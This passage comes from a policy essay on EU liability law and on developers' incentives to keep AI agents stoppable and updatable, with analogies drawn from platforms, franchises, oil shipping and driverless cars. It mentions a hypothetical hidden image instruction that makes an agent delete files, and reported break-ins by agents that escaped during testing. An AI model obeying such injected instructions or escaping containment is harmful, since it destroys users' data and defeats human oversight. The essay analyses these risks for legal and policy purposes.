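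Control also matters for two defences in article 11. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect results from software within its control, or from a lack of updates necessary for safety. The other defence covers development risks, which are defects that nobody could have discovered with the available scientific and technical knowledge. Courts measure that knowledge by the most advanced research accessible anywhere, and ignore what the manufacturer knew. If the manufacturer kept control after release, courts also consider knowledge that emerged during that period.

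The definition covers updates rather than supervision. A developer that can stop a customer's agent but cannot change it would probably not have control on that ground alone, so it can keep a stop function without worrying about losing these defences. But most developers that can stop an agent can also update it.

### One developer that keeps access and one that doesn't

Suppose two developers start selling the same household agent in January 2027. One can update every copy. The other sells a version that runs entirely on the customer's computer and gives up the ability to update it. In June a researcher discovers that an instruction hidden in an image can make the agent delete every file it can reach. In September this happens to a family with no backup of its photographs.

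Both agents had the weakness from the start, so both developers would need the development-risk defence. The developer that kept access can't use it, because researchers learned about the weakness while that developer still had control. It could have sent out a fix in June, and if the family had ignored the fix, the developer would probably have avoided liability. The developer that gave up access can argue that nobody could have discovered the weakness in January. It might still lose, since hidden instructions were already a well-known hazard. As with force majeure, the outcome depends on whether the court considers the general danger or the exact trick.

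| What went wrong | Developer with update access | Developer without it |
|---|---|---|
| A weakness that experts could have found before release | Liable | Liable |
| A weakness that became discoverable only after release | Liable | Probably not liable |
| A faulty update by the developer | Liable | Does not arise |
| A new threat that nobody fixed | Liable, unless the owner failed to install a fix | Probably not liable, unless selling without updates was itself a defect |
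| Dangerous behaviour that the agent learned in use | Liable | Probably liable for designing it to learn that way |

The last row relies on the recitals, which state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm the behaviour causes. A developer that has stopped updating an agent therefore still can't use the agent's unpredictability as an excuse.

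The second and fourth rows show how a developer could save money by giving up access. Suppose that threats that emerge after release would cause €4 million of expected harm if nobody fixed them, or €1 million if somebody spent €1 million on fixes. The developer with access expects to pay €2 million in total. The developer without access expects to pay €4 million if courts always reject its defences, but less than €2 million if courts accept them more than half the time. For threats of this kind, the directive has some of the weakness of an actual-control rule.

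Several things limit the effect. The directive does not require developers to provide updates, but a court could decide that people are entitled to expect them for a household agent, and treat an agent that cannot be fixed as defective from the start. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of most connected products, including software, to deal with vulnerabilities during a support period. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep access to their agents.

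It is also unclear how a developer can give up the "ability" to supply updates. Almost any existing company could write a corrected version and post it on its website. If that counts, developers will rarely lose control, and the definition comes close to a capacity rule. If control requires a connection to the copies already in use, a developer can end its control by closing the connection. The broader interpretation gives developers a better incentive, though it would be harsh on a small developer that has stopped working on a product.

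### Models that anyone can download

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university publishes a free and open-source model for other researchers, and a company builds it into an agent and sells it, the company is liable for defects in the model, but the university is not.

A company that publishes its own model for free may not benefit from the open-source exemption. The directive treats a free product as commercial if the manufacturer supplies it in the course of business, and its recitals give the example of products distributed in a sponsoring campaign. A developer that publishes a model to attract customers for its paid services is doing something similar. Its licence may also be too restrictive, since the recitals describe open-source software as software that anyone may freely run, study, change and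 redistribute.

If another company substantially modifies the model outside the developer's control and puts it back on the market, that company becomes a manufacturer too. It can escape liability by proving that the damage came from a part it had not modified. This rule is sensible for a machine with separate parts, but it may be almost unworkable for a model because retraining can change all its weights at once.

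### Which losses the directive covers

Only natural persons can claim under the directive. They can claim for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for most damage to property, and for lost or corrupted data. They cannot claim for property used exclusively for work, or for data used for work, even if they also used it privately. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy are not grounds for a claim by themselves.

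These limits exclude most of the victims in the earlier examples. The family can claim the cost of restoring its photographs, but the hospital cannot claim for its records because it is not a natural person. The pharmacist cannot claim for the spoiled medicines because they were used exclusively for work. The small hotel whose website went down for a weekend and the man whose agent agreed to a sponsorship in Davos cannot claim either, because their losses were purely financial. Much of what AI agents do is office work, and the directive covers very little of the damage they can cause there.

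The wiki operator has a better claim if she runs her site only as a hobby and the agents destroyed its data. But a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means using it for the first time in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI could argue that it was still testing its agents, and this argument would probably succeed if it ran the tests outside the Union. The exemption matters greatly for controllability, because a developer may run tests without safeguards that it would never switch off in a product.

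The directive makes it easier for eligible claimants to obtain evidence. The court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the technical complexity of an AI system makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the damage. If the product was defective, a hacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. A developer whose product was too easy to hack must therefore pay even when someone else exploited the weakness, unlike the owner of the stolen car in *Franck*.

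Excluded victims can still rely on national law, including guardianship and vicarious liability. The directive may nonetheless interfere with one of the more promising national solutions, which is to hold the developer liable as guardian of the agent's structure. Member states cannot keep stricter rules on matters the directive covers, though they can keep claims that rest on other grounds. A developer sued as guardian could argue that the claim is really one for a defect, which the directive governs. If courts accepted this argument, private victims would lose a claim that does not depend on whether the developer kept access to the agent. The argument would be weaker for business losses, which the directive leaves to national law.

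### What changes on 9 December 2026

Member states must bring their laws into line with the directive by 9 December 2026 and inform the European Commission when they have done so. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date set by a correction in May 2026 to remove a one-day gap. If a country is late, victims generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company, because a directive binds governments. Judges would have to interpret the old national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

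The rules will vary a little between countries. A member state that already holds manufacturers liable for undiscoverable defects may keep doing so if it notifies the Commission by the same deadline. Others may introduce such liability for specific product categories if they can justify it in the public interest. A country that introduced it for AI agents would remove one of the main advantages of giving up update access.

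Agents that were on the market earlier remain under the 1985 rules at first. But the recitals treat a substantial modification as a new release, even if it comes from an update or the system's own continuous learning. A large update in 2027 could therefore bring an older agent under the stricter new directive. Routine fixes would not, so the directive gives developers no reason to avoid them.

### The duty to allow human oversight

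The AI Act, the EU's main regulation on AI, requires developers to make control possible, rather than making people liable because they had it. Under article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority.

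The Act does not give victims a right to compensation, but a breach of article 14 could help them win a claim under the product liability directive. Under that directive, a court presumes a defect if the victim proves that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. Suppose an AI-controlled medical device injures a patient and the nurse has no way to stop it. The patient could prove that the stop function was missing, and the manufacturer would then have to show that the device was safe anyway. If the injury was typical of such a defect, the court would also presume that the defect caused it. The directive's recitals give another example of a breach that leads to a presumption of defect, a product that does not keep logs required by law.

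Lawyers could also use article 14 under national fault rules. Section 823 of the German code also makes people liable for breaking a law intended to protect others, and the pharmacist's lawyer could argue that article 14 is such a law. Even if the court disagreed, it could treat the article as evidence of what a careful developer would have done.

The duty in article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk mainly because of its purpose, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets credit, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product. Acting without human approval does not make an agent high-risk, so article 14 would probably not cover the travel agency's booking agent, even if it could bring down many hotel websites.

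A package of amendments called the AI omnibus postponed the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, the patient cannot rely on article 14 to establish the presumption of a defect. Systems already on the market when the duties begin will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly. This gives developers a reason to release systems without a stop function before the deadline and then change them as little as possible.

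### Whether regulation is enough

The European Parliament returned to the dispute about liability on 22 October 2026, after the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's agents. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, said that withdrawing the AI Liability Directive was a big mistake and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Stanciuc reports that the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Van Sparrentak compared AI companies to a phone charger manufacturer, whom everyone would hold liable if a charger exploded in someone's house.

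Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who had helped negotiate the omnibus, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook and that Europe needed less regulation. The Commission largely agrees. Síkela said the AI Act and the product liability directive already cover certain aspects of liability. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, repeatedly described the Act as sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents.

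There is a good argument for relying on regulation. A regulator can require a stop function before anyone is hurt, and does not need a victim who can identify the agent and afford a lawyer. It can also influence a developer that could not pay for the harm from a catastrophe. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. These powers do not depend on the delayed rules for high-risk systems. The office has sent some developers questions about their safety practices.

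But Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist and one of the AI Act's lead negotiators, has pointed out that fines do not compensate victims. According to Soares, he also objects that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation when an AI system makes its own decisions. The product liability directive answers part of this objection. It also makes van Sparrentak's comparison less apt, because from December the maker of an agent that destroys a family's photographs will be in much the same position as the maker of the charger. Benifei's objection is strongest for victims the directive leaves out, such as businesses and people harmed during a test, and for claims against deployers that failed to supervise an agent they had bought.

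The Commission's 2022 reasoning also weakens its present position. It called safety and liability "two sides of the same coin", because safety rules reduce risks without eliminating them and liability gives companies a reason to obey those rules. It warned that without European legislation, businesses could face 27 different liability regimes, and estimated that its proposal would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market. Withdrawing the proposal simplified EU law, but a company selling agents in several countries still has to follow each country's liability rules. The Commission had also postponed strict liability partly because sufficiently dangerous systems were not yet widely available, a claim that is much harder to defend in 2026.

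Reviving the old text would do little about agents that escape during a test, because that text created no new duties of care. Legislators who want liability to cover testing would have to create such a duty, for example by requiring developers to confine agents under test and be able to stop them, or adopt a strict liability rule, which does not require a breach of duty.

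## What happened where liability followed control in other fields

No published study seems to measure whether custodial liability leads companies to build AI agents that are easier or harder to control. Courts have decided few cases about agents, and companies rarely explain why they left a feature out. The closest research on AI concerns blame, insurance and theory. Older industries offer better evidence because in some of them the law changed and someone recorded what companies did afterward.

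### Jurors, insurers and models of the market

A company that argues "the system did it" may pay less even if the law rejects that defence. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 199 Americans acted as mock jurors. They read about accidents such as a data loss and divided the fault among the victim, the AI system's user, the company that deployed it and the system itself. About 36% blamed the system. The researchers then told them that a system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the system, depending on how the researchers counted, some of the blame moved to the user or the victim instead of the company.

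In most American states, any fault that jurors assign to the victim reduces the damages. If they moved 20% of the fault for a $100,000 loss from the machine to the victim, the victim would recover $20,000 less. The participants decided alone after reading short descriptions, whereas real jurors hear evidence and argue with each other. The experiment also covers only what companies gain from denying control in court, not what they build.

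Another experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), is closer to the question of design. Pairs of players ran competing technology companies and chose safe or unsafe development in each round. The maximum risk of a setback to the player's own company was set at 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. That risk resembles expected liability, but players could not escape it by making their product harder to control. Surveys of practitioners have covered other topics. *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, 2025) covers the ethical views and practices of 414 people in 43 countries, and *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) covers the safety concerns of developers who reuse other companies' models.

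Insurers may eventually have the missing data, since they see both a customer's precautions and its claims. Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here* reports that underwriters now look for strong audit trails and human oversight, but an expert quoted in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* could not confirm that AI governance was yet a standard or decisive criterion. A firm that sells specialist insurance for AI agents, and so benefits from alarm about their risks, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may sit in conventional policies not designed for them (Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). An insurer that doesn't know it is covering an agent will not offer a discount for a stop function.

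Economists have also modelled the problem. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) concludes that making the operator of an AI system liable can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the system. In *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024), the manufacturer chooses how many situations the system handles without a human, which is close to choosing how controllable it is. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies several competing companies and may invest too little in safety because it doesn't receive the full benefit. Making the developer liable leads to a similar result, since the companies bargain over fees. This fits Sykes's point that solvent companies can shift liability by contract. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and none of these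 models replaces data on what real developers do.

### Online services that checked and those that didn't

The best-known case of a company being worse off for exercising control comes from the early internet. CompuServe, an American online service, carried a newsletter called *Rumorville*, which it did not review before the publisher uploaded it. A competitor of the newsletter sued CompuServe over allegedly defamatory statements in it. Judge Leisure (1991) ruled for CompuServe in *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc*. As Internet Library explains, the court treated the service as a distributor, like a library or a newsstand, which is liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the defamation.

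Its rival Prodigy screened messages for offensive language and appointed "board leaders" to enforce its guidelines. In October 1994 an unidentified user of its Money Talk board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud. The brokerage sued, and in May 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy was a publisher. The court attributed Prodigy's greater exposure to its "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control" (opinion reproduced by Issues in Internet Law). This was close to an actual-control rule, and Prodigy would have been safer under it if it had never looked at its users' messages.

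The judge considered the objection that networks would now stop moderating, but he thought it wrongly assumed that the market would not pay them for the extra control and liability. Developers of AI agents have similar commercial reasons to keep a stop function, although nobody had time to find out whether the judge was right about online services.

The ruling settled only Prodigy's status, although Quartz (2026) describes the case as a victory for the brokerage. MediaLawLetter (1995) reported that a trial would still have to determine whether the statements were false and whether Prodigy had taken enough care. There was no trial. According to RCFP's *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995), Stratton Oakmont dropped its $200 million suit that October and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's attempt to overturn the ruling. Congress intervened the following February. The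 episode is good evidence that lawyers and legislators took the perverse incentive seriously, but it doesn't show how many services would have stopped moderating.

Congress responded with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which gives online services immunity for most third-party content, according to the Digital Media Law Project. It also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Prodigy could therefore moderate without becoming liable as a publisher, but a service that never moderated was immune too. A similar immunity for developers of AI agents would remove the penalty for control without giving them a reason to build it in. The developer whose agent might wipe a hospital's records would spend €3 million on control features and save nothing in damages.

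European law had a milder version of the problem. Under the EU's 2000 directive on electronic commerce, a service that stored other people's content was generally not liable for it unless it knew of something illegal and failed to act. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), a trade mark case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace loses this protection if it plays an "active role" that gives it knowledge of, or control over, the sellers' data. Helping sellers promote or better present their offers could count. Platforms worried that checking for illegal listings might count too, although the court later held that YouTube did not become active merely by using software to detect copyright infringement.

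Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied to all platforms since February 2024, addresses this worry. A service does not lose its protection solely because it carries out voluntary checks in good faith and with diligence, but it has to act on anything illegal it finds. This is a better model than section 230 for an AI agent's logs, because it would let a developer read them without becoming liable for doing so, but would not let the developer ignore what it found.

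AI developers have less opportunity than platforms to avoid liability by not monitoring. If a platform stops moderating, the posts are still its users' words, but a developer has already trained the model and usually chosen its safeguards. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) contrasts telephone companies, which are not liable for what callers say, with newspapers, which are liable for what they print. He describes a German ruling of June 2026 that held Google liable for its AI search summaries because they expressed Google's own business activities. On that reasoning, a developer that stopped reading its agent's logs would still be liable for what the agent wrote.

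### Franchises and safety manuals

Fast-food chains have a similar problem with independent franchisees, who run restaurants under the chain's name and use its methods. A chain wants to control these restaurants because one bad one can damage the whole brand. But American courts often hold the chain liable if it controlled, or had the right to control, the part of the business that caused the harm. In *Miller v. McDonald's* (1997), a customer bit into a sapphire in a Big Mac. An Oregon appeals court let her claim against the chain go ahead, partly because the franchise agreement gave McDonald's so much control over how the restaurant handled food.

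In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), by contrast, the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that Domino's was not liable for a supervisor's alleged sexual harassment of an employee. Domino's set detailed standards for making pizza, but the franchisee controlled hiring and discipline. The ruling lets a chain protect its product without being liable for everything its franchisees do. It also gives the chain a reason not to supervise how franchisees handle harassment, even if the chain would handle it better.

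Lawyers commonly advise franchisors to control what protects the brand and leave the rest to the franchisee. The rule can also discourage safety advice. *Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks 2002) cites a case in which the plaintiff made a preliminary showing that Standard Oil controlled a contractor's training, largely because the company had given the contractor safety manuals. Brooks also reports research by James Rebitzer on petrochemical companies, which often hired outsiders to train and supervise some workers even though the companies could have done it better themselves. This is close to the effect Arlen and MacLeod predict.

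The rule in these cases lies between an actual-control rule and a capacity rule, because a company can be liable for a right to control that it never used, but can avoid liability by never acquiring the right. We can't tell from the court cases how many chains gave up useful supervision. Many kept a lot of it, presumably because the brand was worth the risk. A model developer faces a similar choice when it decides what to require of the integrators that build on its model. If it insists on approving large payments, it risks liability for the payments it approves. It can drop that requirement by changing a contract, which is easier than redesigning the model and attracts less attention.

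### Small companies in dangerous industries

A company that wants to avoid liability may give up a whole activity instead of supervising it less. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards such as workplace exposures that cause disease many years later. A small company may no longer exist by the time the victims sue, which gives large companies an extra reason to hand it the dangerous work. Ringleb and Wiggins trace this incentive to changes in American liability law in the early 1970s and link those changes to small corporations entering risky industries. Brooks quotes their estimate that the wish to evade liability increased the number of small corporations in the US economy by roughly 20%.

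The number of small companies is only indirect evidence of evasion, because new companies can also enter a market when liability raises costs and prices, even if all of them can pay their debts. To establish evasion, a researcher would have to follow a particular task from a large company to a small one and check whether the small one could pay for an accident.

A later study, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, examined pollution itself, comparing American states with and without strict liability for polluters and using changes in their laws over time. Strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of toxic releases, once the researchers allowed for the possibility that pollution had influenced which states adopted it. The effect varied with company size. Small companies, partly sheltered from liability, may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown.

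Both studies concern stricter liability for companies of very different wealth. Their findings apply well to AI agents, because a large developer can license its model to a small company that runs the risky service. Moving the work is also much easier than it was for a chemical manufacturer, which had to find someone with a suitable plant, while a software company can start up with a rented server and close a month later. But the harm from an AI agent may appear within hours, while the small company still exists and can be sued, even if it can't pay.

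### Who carried the oil

The American oil industry offers another test of the same prediction, with a different result. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Ship owners and operators were already strictly liable for spills, but the Act raised the federal limits on what they had to pay and let states set their own rules. Twenty of the 23 coastal states put no limit on liability. Industry observers expected the large oil companies to leave shipping to small operators with old tankers and little money.

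Brooks used shipping records for about 20 large oil companies from 1982 to 1996 and found the opposite. The table also includes his figures for tanker capacity and spills.

| Year | Large companies' share of crude carried by water within the US | Their share of US-registered tanker capacity | Oil spilled by tankers and barges, in thousands of gallons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 27.9% | 31% | 4,016 |
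| 1989 | 28.8% | 31% | 12,047 |
| 1990 | 62.2% | 30% | 5,969 |
| 1991 | 64.4% | 31% | 334 |
| 1992 | 67.0% | 32% | 267 |
| 1996 | 66.7% | 42% | 1,382 |

Brooks used Britain, where the law did not change, as a comparison. Between 1989 and 1990 the large companies increased the crude they carried in tankers by 114% in the United States but by only 12% in Britain, and the British increase had disappeared by 1991.

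Brooks uses an example to explain why companies might take on more of the risk. A company has a job that could cause damage of 1,000. It can do the job carefully itself for an expected profit of 79, or hire a supplier with assets of only 500, which will take less care because it has less to lose. If victims can never collect from the company, the two earn 86 together by using the supplier. But if the company may have to pay whatever the supplier can't, doing the job itself is better once the chance of having to pay exceeds 70%. If the damage doubles to 2,000, the threshold falls to about 57%. Higher liability can therefore give a company a reason to keep control, provided victims have a good enough chance of collecting from it.

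The evidence is less clear than the headline figure suggests. The large companies' share of oil carried more than doubled in 1990, although the Act became law only in August of that year and their share of tanker capacity did not rise. Companies may have anticipated the law after the spill, and Brooks notes that fleets take time to change. But part of such a large one-year jump could reflect a change in who was recorded as a ship's operator. Brooks also cannot separate the effect of higher damages from the effect of greater liability for contractors, because both increased together. The fall in spills has other possible causes, including better inspections.

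Many of the companies also protected their assets by moving their American shipping into subsidiaries, often with unrelated names, and Texaco took its name off 31 tankers. Subsidiaries let the companies keep control of the ships while putting less of the parent's money at risk. An AI developer could do the same by having a subsidiary run its agents. A court held Exxon criminally liable for its shipping subsidiary because Exxon controlled it, so the developer would be safest if it left its subsidiary alone.

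The oil companies had a lot to lose, and their tankers were hard to hide. The largest AI developers also have a lot to lose, though their assets might not cover the damage from a catastrophe. Their control is harder for outsiders to see. They can also give it up faster, since a developer can publish a model's weights in an afternoon, while selling a fleet takes years.

### Two objections to strict liability for AI

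Strict liability attracted more support in 2026 after the break-ins by AI agents. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The last two objections imply that it would make developers keep too much control, not too little.

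A developer that had to pay for harm done by every copy of its model would be reluctant to publish the weights. Fewer open models would be a loss to researchers and to small companies that can't afford a large developer's prices. But the developer could still switch off a model it had not published, so this objection to liability is strongest for models that can do little damage. For models that are good at hacking, being able to switch them off may matter more than openness.

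The oil figures make the objection about customers plausible. A developer that is liable for a travel agency's booking agent might run the booking service itself, as the oil companies apparently did with shipping. One company would then control both the model and the permissions, which would make supervision easier. But it would also compete with its customers, and could use its control of the model to drive them out.

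A company can also reduce its risk without taking over the business. Some oil companies kept hiring independent carriers but set up costly systems to inspect their ships. A developer could likewise inspect an agency's settings before giving it access to the model, or charge more if the agency refused a spending cap. This would preserve more competition than a takeover, as long as the inspections did not themselves expose the developer to new liability.

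### Manufacturers that stay liable after the sale

Evidence from manufacturing better supports the hypothesis that liability encourages better design. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore 1993) compared manufacturers' liability costs with their research spending and new products. At low to moderate levels, higher liability costs were associated with more innovation. At the sample average, liability raised the ratio of research spending to sales by 15%. At very high levels, the effect became negative. The effect was stronger for research on products than on production processes, as one would expect if courts were paying more attention to defective designs.

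Lawyers call American product liability strict, but in design-defect cases courts often ask whether the manufacturer could reasonably have chosen a safer design. That makes it close to a capacity rule. A power saw manufacturer can be liable for a saw that cut off a customer's finger in his own garage if the saw should have had a guard. The manufacturer therefore can't reduce its liability by giving up control of the saw, but it might reduce it a good deal by designing a guard.

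Research spending is only a rough measure of safety, because a company can spend it on a new product that is no safer than the old one. The negative effect at high levels of liability is also a warning for AI, where the potential damages may be much larger than any in the study. A jury can see that a guard is missing, and a missing stop function or spending cap is about as easy to see, but it is harder to judge whether a developer should have trained a model differently.

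### A supervisor for a driverless car

German road law uses both liability and direct requirements to keep driverless cars under control. A car's keeper, usually its owner, must have insurance and is liable without fault for injuries and damage the car causes in operation. The keeper is liable even after supervising the car carefully, unless force majeure caused the harm. Since 2021, the keeper of a car that drives itself without a driver on board must also arrange for a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the car off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes when it can't continue by itself. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car constantly. If the radio connection fails, the car must bring itself to a safe state.

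The keeper's insurance must cover the supervisor too. The victim can therefore claim from the keeper without proving that the supervisor was inattentive, and the keeper has no reason to dismiss the supervisor to look less in control. The law caps the keeper's strict liability at €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage. The keeper must have a supervisor however large or small the damages might be, so the cap does not remove the reason to keep control.

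Liability can discourage developers from testing for dangers, so Ramakrishnan wants the government or credible independent experts to make sure developers investigate them. German law similarly requires the authorities to approve a driverless car and the area where it will drive before it carries passengers, so the keeper can't save money by not checking whether the stop function works.

The rule would transfer most easily to agents that a known company runs on known machines. A car has a number plate, a registered keeper and an insurer, but an agent may have none of these and can copy itself. One supervisor may be able to handle several cars that occasionally need help, but could hardly follow thousands of agents that each take hundreds of actions a minute. The supervisor would need software to select which actions to review, and that software could miss an important one.

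The German rule is also weak evidence about what liability achieves by itself. Because the law requires a supervisor for every driverless car, nobody can tell how many keepers would have hired one just to avoid paying damages.
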